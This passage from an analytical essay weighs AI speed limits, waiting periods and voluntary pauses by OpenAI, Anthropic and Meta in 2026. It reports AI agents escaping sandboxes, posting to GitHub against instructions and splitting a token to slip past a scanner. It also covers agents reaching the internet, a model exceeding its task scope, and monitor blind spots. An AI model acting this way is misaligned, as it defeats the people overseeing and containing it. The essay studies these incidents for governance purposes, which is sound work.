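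Differences in tokenization could distort comparisons between the two companies most involved in the debate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they really are. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right about the adjustment, since scoring per byte removes the distortion if both models predict the same text.

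Agreeing on which text to test models on is harder. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals don't have this code, and OpenAI would have good reasons not to share it. A public text wouldn't work either, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well. An independent body could keep a secret test text, but developers would have to trust that body and let it run their models. Even then, a test made of code might miss improvements in biology.

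The most serious objection is that the score leaves out gains made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's own graph. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. It would have more effect now, since the scores improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

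Even these comparisons within one company are uncertain. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, uncorrected scores would understate progress. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

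Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. A more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy has risen to match, so perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose two models answer questions with two options, and a lower score is better. The first gives its chosen option 80% and is right 80% of the time, so it scores 0.50. The second gives its chosen option 99% and is right 85% of the time, but it scores 0.70 because it is so confident when it is wrong. This matters less for a safety limit than for choosing between two similar models, because a limit needs only a rough measure of general ability.

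Developers could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that a company could easily worsen a model's score while barely reducing the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer who knew the test text could easily make a model score worse on it deliberately. Keeping the text secret would help against this too.

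Choosing where to set the limit may be harder than correcting the measurement. Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. The lowest achievable score is also unknown. He expects that near this floor, small improvements in the score will correspond to large gains in intelligence, so setting the limit slightly too low could be a large mistake.

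Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss and a perplexity score would partly capture. It is reasonable to publish the score and use it as a warning that a model needs more testing, but it would miss too much to be the only trigger for a restriction.

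### Waiting periods

A developer can avoid some of these measurement problems by restricting every important new model for a fixed time. One example is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model may do capabilities research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the wait begins when training ends. It could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

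The exemption for safety work is sensible, because the wait is supposed to give people time to study the model, which they can't do without running it. But the boundary is difficult to draw, and Anthropic decides which projects count. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research and also make the model a better research assistant.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would let a qualified agency extend an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

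The comparison makes sense if each model helps build the next. Suppose, as a simplification, that work on a new generation cannot begin until the latest model is available for research. If a generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 60-day wait by 33%. If AI assistance later cuts the build time to 30 days, the same waits lengthen the cycle by 47% and 200%. The rule's effect therefore grows from small to large as progress speeds up. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the real delay would be smaller.

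A calendar rule still needs a threshold, because someone must decide which models have to wait. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover significantly more capable ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If each was only slightly better than the one before, perhaps none would have to wait, even though the last might be much better than the first. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait. They would also need a rule for when training ends, since developers often continue to train a model already in use.

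### Conditions for resuming

The table below sets each proposal against the five parts.

| Proposal | Quantity | Level | Who decides | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber level | Cyber ability, from tests and expert judgement | Automates attacks on reasonably defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its safety group | No external or large-scale internal deployment without the relevant safeguards | OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
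| OpenAI, Critical cyber level | The same | Builds exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same | Halt further development | OpenAI specifies Critical-level safeguards and judges them sufficient |
| Pachocki's common limits | Log-perplexity and other measurements | None yet | Developers jointly, by a process still to be agreed | Do not go beyond the limit | A milestone in monitoring, still to be chosen |
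| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Capability compared with existing models | Advances the frontier | Anthropic | No use in capabilities research | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's legal minimum | The same | Significantly more capable | Not settled, though an agency could extend the wait | The same | 60 to 90 days pass, unless extended |

OpenAI's levels specify in the most detail what starts a restriction, and the waiting periods specify most clearly what ends one. But reaching a set date doesn't show that the model is safe. If researchers found a serious fault on the thirteenth day, Anthropic would need a reason other than the date to keep waiting. It has allowed for this in its training delay, which it will extend beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A law could also set a minimum wait and require evidence of safety before the restriction ends, though developers would then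 not know how long the wait could last.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages at which the company now asks for evidence: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one concrete test, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape the isolated environment and reach the internet. Other judgements are less concrete, such as whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. OpenAI's determinations "may" go to its Safety Advisory Group, and the word "may" suggests that some do not.

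Stein-Perlman doubts that this kind of evidence can be strong enough. He thinks nobody knows how to show convincingly that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. This is a serious problem for Pachocki's limits, which are supposed to hold until monitoring improves. It is less serious for a narrow restriction, because a developer that has removed one tool because of one fault only has to show that it has fixed that fault.

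Even that can take a lot of use. In the invented example in the previous section, an agent broke into someone else's system once in every 50,000 sessions with internet tools. Suppose the developer removes the tools, attempts a repair and then restores them for a small group for 10,000 sessions. If the repair did nothing, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no break-in. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would need about 150,000 sessions. At full service this would take less than a day, but a trial group running 1,000 sessions a day would need 150 days, far longer than any of the proposed waiting periods. Simulated sessions would be faster, but Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

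## What developers have held back on their own

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave a few people a model built to work alone for very long periods, watched closely how it behaved in real use, and suspended it because of what it saw. This was one of about a dozen reductions in deployment that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that year without a government order. In several cases, people lost a model they were already using, but those people worked inside the companies.

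### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a new model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Earlier models usually gave up. In one internal evaluation, the new model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat program, but the benchmark's rules called for a post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

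In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

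OpenAI paused internal deployment and turned these incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. To test these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI acknowledges that replays are an imperfect test, since the model may not try the same thing twice.

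OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. It did not say when the pause began, how long it lasted or how many employees lost access to the model. On 21 July, according to KTVU, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during a test of models without their usual guardrails, so it does not refute OpenAI's statement about the repaired model. But it does show that OpenAI had fixed one internal use of its models while a more serious gap remained in another.

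### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for frontier models that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its workloads (separate jobs, such as a training run or an evaluation) one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

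Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. That is right only if internal use of the long-running model doesn't count as development. Fortune adds that work on customer-facing products continued.

By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the stricter security requirements that led to the 7 August pause, but a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so researchers studying the model's faults should have regained access before those working to improve its abilities.

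OpenAI's new monitoring system can also lead to much smaller pauses. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent might therefore continue for up to an hour, which is how long the long-running model needed to get out of the sandbox.

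The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips and monitored everything they ran, it could run about 17% fewer agents, so the safeguards would reduce internal use somewhat even without a pause.

### The September pause and the evidence that it ended

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

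OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders learned that the pause was over about three weeks after it ended. The news reports all take the resumption date from OpenAI without independent confirmation.

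OpenAI's repairs produced more results. The company had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

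OpenAI patched what the agents had found and concluded that the agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a more difficult route. Perhaps for that reason, when OpenAI resumed frontier training, it gave the models no internet access, and it intends to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate.

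Outside evidence on OpenAI's safeguards is mixed. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review was separate from the September pause, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to resume on 1 October.

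The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November fits OpenAI's account but does not confirm the date, because OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before 20 September.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra entirely, halting its rollout on 28 September before a public release due in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

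In Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), Saachi Jain of OpenAI described the difficulty of keeping a model within the limits of its task without making it negligent when it meets an obstacle. A model that gives up whenever it is blocked is of little use, but one that always looks for a workaround may do what the long-running model did. Setting a pass mark for this balance is hard, and OpenAI did not say publicly how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

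OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but the delay for customers was fairly short. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement. Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a better model than GPT-6 Astra, which they could use in the meantime. The price comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra, was already on sale.

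The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was no less capable. By OpenAI's account, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also rated it Critical in cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. The monitoring might catch a model that exceeds its instructions, but the filters mainly address malicious users, who were not the reason for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra.

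### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest hold was on Mythos. Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". From April, selected organisations could use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so the last two months were a restricted release rather than a complete hold.

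In the summer Anthropic restricted its testing and training. It reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Like OpenAI's July pause, these measures restricted models during training and testing and did not reduce customers' access.

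Besides the pretraining delay and the pause in general releases, Amodei's November essay described a delay in one model's internal deployment. Johnson applies the six weeks to that delay as well.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to improve alignment as well as to protect its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

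The pause in general releases, which depends on better misuse classifiers, is harder to date. Amodei said only that the pause was recent, without naming the models or giving a start date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause began after that and was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it, or Anthropic did not apply it to those updates.

In the remaining case, Anthropic put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei described the delay in the past tense, so it may have ended by 30 November. He did not name the model, which may be one of those whose release is on hold.

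These delays can end at different times. For example, better classifiers would allow Anthropic to release a model to the public but would do little to protect the next model's weights. Anthropic's 14-day wait is separate from all three.

### Meta's delay and the cases in order

Meta's case is the least documented. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. In August, a Muse model had broken into another company's systems after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, but it is unclear whether this caused the delay.

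The table lists the cases in order of start date or, where that is unknown, the date by which the developer had disclosed them. "Unclear" means the developer's public account does not settle the point.

| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | What it reduced | Stated reason | Length | Condition for resuming | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Time for defenders to repair software | About four months | Stronger safeguards | Anyone could see there was no general release |
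| Before July | OpenAI, long-running model | Internal use | Model got around its sandbox and a scanner | Unclear | New tests and monitoring | Nobody, apart from the GitHub post |
| July | OpenAI, frontier models in research clusters | Inference with code execution or internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by workload | New controls for each workload | No known check |
| July or August | OpenAI, latest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning | Time to secure environments and extend monitoring | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Safeguards in place, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | No known check |
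| 7 August | OpenAI, Astra | Internal work below the new security standard | Possible Critical cyber capability | Varied by workload | Each workload meets the standard | No known check |
| By 31 August | Anthropic, several models | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Security and alignment | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear | Perhaps the outside testers |
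| By 15 September | Meta, a Muse model | Launch | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody without the original date |
| 20 September | OpenAI, most capable models | Training, evaluation and internal inference with tools | Research model reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs and no internet access in training | No known check of the dates |
| 28 September | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Model did not reliably stay within its task | Permanent | None, since GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it | Anyone could see there was no release |
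| By 26 October | Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | Protection of weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress | Investors, through the prospectus |
| By 30 November | Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Misuse classifiers below standard | Open | Better classifiers | Anyone, once Anthropic names the models |
| By 30 November | Anthropic, one frontier model | Full internal use | More testing and stronger controls needed | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps its embedded evaluators |

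### Who lost access

In four of the 12 cases, the developer held back a release. In five it mainly restricted use inside the company, and in three the decision affected only training or testing. No developer took a released model away from customers in any of these cases. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after its release, but the table excludes this because a government ordered it.

Developers have sometimes suspended models that people rely on. In four of the five internal cases, OpenAI interrupted work that was already under way, and it says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Developers have been more willing to impose such disruption on their own researchers than on paying customers.

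Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation. A customer who loses a model for 11 days may leave for a competitor, while a researcher will still be an employee. The location of the danger also explains a good deal, because most of the faults that prompted these reductions appeared in training, evaluation or internal use, often in models without their normal safeguards. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra from customers, for example, would not have fixed a sandbox in OpenAI's research cluster.

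The September pause comes closest of the cases in the table to testing these explanations. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than three weeks, and the pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's later statement refers only to internal inference, so customers apparently kept the model and its tools. Leaving their access in place was defensible if the fault lay in the research environment, but customers' agents might have had the same fault if it came from the model's willingness to look for ways around restrictions. The public evidence doesn't show which it was, and there is no case from 2026 in which a developer found a serious fault in ordinary customer use and had to decide whether to restrict access.

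The table may also miss some reductions. A company can narrow access by tightening the filters on a released model without announcing it, and customers may notice only that the model refuses more often. A company can also present an ordinary delay as caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it little choice, in ways that are not obvious. For example, a chip shortage could delay a launch just as a safety concern could.

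The scope of these restrictions is harder to establish than their dates. OpenAI has not published how many employees lost access to the long-running model, or what share of Astra work stopped in August. Anthropic did not say how far it limited the model whose full internal deployment it delayed. Letting only 50 of 5,000 employees keep a model would severely restrict most staff, but it might hardly slow research if those 50 ran most of the company's agents.

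Dates can be vague too. Moving pretraining "from November to January" could mean a delay of about 5 to 13 weeks, and Anthropic has said only that the delay is at least six. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough for pretraining to begin. Amodei himself writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

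Still, some of these claims are more credible than others. Anthropic told investors about the pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches is generally scornful of the announcement but accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The transfer of more than 100 employees would also be hard to invent, since those employees know whether they changed jobs. There is less evidence of this kind for the other internal restrictions. OpenAI disclosed the suspension of its long-running model only after restoring access, when it was too late for anyone to check whether the model had stopped.

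## Whether one developer can usefully act alone

A developer that restricts its own model bears most of the burden, while the benefit depends partly on what other developers do. The usual objection to acting alone is that customers move to rivals, the cautious developer loses influence over the industry, and total risk may not fall. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

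### What happens when customers move to a rival

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer withdraws a model that accounts for 100 units of risky use, each carrying one unit of expected harm. Customers take 70 of those units to a rival and give up the other 30. The rival's model is 1.2 times as risky per unit, perhaps because its filters are weaker, so the 70 units now carry 70 × 1.2 = 84 units of expected harm. Total expected harm falls by only 16, but the developer's own records would show a fall of 100.

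If s is the share of use that moves and r is the risk of the rival's model relative to the withdrawn one, then:

net reduction = 100 × (1 − s × r)

The withdrawal increases total harm when s × r is greater than 1, where s is the share of use that moves to the rival's model and r is how many times as risky that model is as the withdrawn one. If 70% of the use moves, harm increases only if the rival's model is more than 1.43 times as risky. If the rival's model is 1.2 times as risky, harm increases only if more than 83% of the use moves. If the rival's model is no riskier than the withdrawn one, the withdrawal can't increase harm, even if all the use moves.

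| Share that moves | Rival half as risky | Equally risky | 1.2 times as risky | Twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 70 | 64 | 40 |
| 70% | 65 | 30 | 16 | −40 |
| 90% | 55 | 10 | −8 | −80 |

Both values depend on the developer and on what it restricts. A developer well ahead of its rivals can achieve more, because malicious users who need the best model can't find an equally good one elsewhere. Removing one tool will probably drive away fewer customers than withdrawing the whole model. But the average rate of leaving can mislead, because the users a restriction blocks have the strongest reason to move. If a developer introduces vetting, for example, most honest customers may stay while nearly all the malicious ones try a rival.

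Some risks don't follow customers to a rival when a developer withdraws its model. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) distinguishes deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one, and gives theft of the model and escape during internal use as examples of the latter. Customers who switch to a rival don't create another copy of the withdrawn model's weights for a thief to steal. And if a model might escape from its developer's test environment, stopping the test prevents that escape whatever rivals do.

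Suppose these risks add another 40 units. A developer that also stops internal use and takes the weights offline removes all 40, so the net reduction in the first example rises from 16 to 56. Even if the rival's model were twice as risky, total harm would stay level. But a developer that turns customers away while its own staff and agents keep using the model would leave much of the 40 in place. The risk of unauthorised actions by customers' agents partly moves with the customers, because withdrawing the model removes its faults but the replacement agents may have faults of their own.

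### What the original pledge required

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, which paired dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic then had to strengthen its security against theft, and the model had to pass intensive expert testing before it was deployed, even internally. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause further scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both.

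The pledge did not depend on what rivals did. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. In the arithmetic above, Anthropic counted all 100 units, regardless of where the customers went. The policy did not change how people were using Claude at the time, so Anthropic was mainly promising holds on future models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and expressed hope that all frontier developers would make similar commitments.

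The pledge remained until version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025. Under that version, if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If it then could not show that its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decided both questions, so even the unconditional pledge relied on Anthropic to judge itself.

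### The conditions in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, but it still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations.

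Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

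Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, although the combined danger from both companies' models may be greatest then. It reasons that its own restraint would achieve least in that case. This is true of risks that would follow customers to the competitor, but not of the risk that Anthropic's own models are stolen or escape.

The lead condition is also hard to apply. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead, and a delay uses up the lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead, considered a two-month lead significant, and its rivals kept their pace, it could delay for only two months. According to WPXI, Amodei said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models its rivals had not released. It concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its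 judgement.

The term "highly capable" narrows the promise further, to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, by asking whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that this means doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. A model that was dangerous only because it was good at cyberattacks would probably not trigger either promise.

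Anthropic can now partly justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies create, an argument it rejected in its 2023 footnote. If it relies heavily on this argument, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision explicitly.

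Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it to. The company has held models back since dropping the pledge, but a rival considering a pause can rely less on Anthropic's discretion than on a public promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on what several developers do. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company admitted this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

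In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it was too uncertain about the risk to make a strong case for others to do the same. Governments had also acted slowly.

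Some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Under its old pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop, perhaps for years, if a model required such security. The company says it could have defined the requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Dropping the pledge was more honest than quietly weakening it, but Anthropic also dropped it shortly before keeping it might have hurt the company.

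Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". Semafor reported that an executive made a similar point to TIME, questioning the sense of unilateral commitments when "competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan's claim is plausible about technical research, which may require access to the newest models. It is less convincing about public credibility, since giving up revenue is one of the few ways a company can show that it believes its own warnings. Kaplan was also talking about a halt in training. A developer that only restricts customers' access can keep training and studying its models, though with less money.

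Holden Karnofsky, who helped create this kind of policy, gave a better reason. He said the old commitments created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal assessments, for little gain in safety. A company that must stop when it finds a dangerous capability has a motive not to find one. But Anthropic could have addressed this problem by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

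Hashim objects that Anthropic writes "cannot" where "will not" would be more accurate. He is right about pausing, because Anthropic could stop serving a model whenever it chose. His objection is weaker for the strongest security, which the company may be unable to build alone.

### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

Anthropic repeated its position on 4 June 2026 in a report on AI systems that build their successors. According to The Irish Times (2026), it said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It thought a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who was in the lead. It also said a poorly coordinated slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers continued, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies to agree on what would start it, what would end it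 and who would oversee it.

Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The release was consistent with what Anthropic had literally proposed, a collective and verifiable pause that nobody else had joined, although Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats it as inconsistent with the call for a pause. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to dismiss, because the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the report, when a reputation for safety could raise its value. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, questioned whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or gain time for its own work. A leading company can profit from a pause that binds everyone, so calling for one is weak evidence of sincerity. Pausing alone would be stronger evidence because the company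 would have to give something up.

### The case for acting alone

Advocates of unilateral restraint first argue that a developer is responsible for its own model because it directly controls that model and not its rivals'. The possibility that someone else will cause harm does not excuse causing it. Anthropic held this view in 2023. People who judge actions only by their effect on total risk will not accept this as a complete argument, but even they should accept the case for restraint against model theft and escape, where one developer's action directly lowers total risk.

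Advocates also argue that when a developer takes a step that hurts its own business, the step is credible evidence of danger. They say governments took notice of Mythos less because of its hacking ability than because Anthropic chose not to release it. In Germany, for example, the head of the federal information security agency responded by calling for a national AI safety institute. But officials learned of the model's ability and Anthropic's decision at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which prompted their response.

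One proposal that goes much further would have Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask other developers to join. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then come under heavy pressure to do the same, because their leaders have suggested that they would stop if others did. The proposal's supporters think slower rivals could not catch up much in three months.

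Critics reply that a company can make this move only once. If nobody follows, it has lost its lead and its next warning will be taken less seriously. They also doubt that customers would reward it. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude seems to have helped its business, but customers could admire that decision and still get an improving product. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, they would have a practical reason to leave.

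Another objection is that a less careful company might take the lead. Critics mention xAI, whose recent models had little outside testing. Supporters doubt that xAI is close, since it sells much of its computing power to Anthropic. They add that it may not matter who leads. If a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, any leader will use it to do so, because none wants to lose control of its models. If alignment is much harder than that, Anthropic will not solve it in time either. But supporters overlook the possibility that alignment is solvable only through expensive, careful work, in which case it matters a great deal who leads.

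The claim that a company can make such a move only once is much weaker when the move is a restriction on deployment. A developer can withhold a model, restore access when the safeguards are ready, and do the same with the next model. Customers may lose patience if this happens often, but the developer does not have to risk its whole position on one decision.

Another argument is that standards spread after one company shows they are workable. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added biological weapons filters like its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. This is fairly good evidence that affordable safeguards can spread, although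 rivals might have adopted some of them anyway. Anthropic's list of successes includes no pause by anyone, so it provides no evidence that pauses spread.

### What the share price shows about cost

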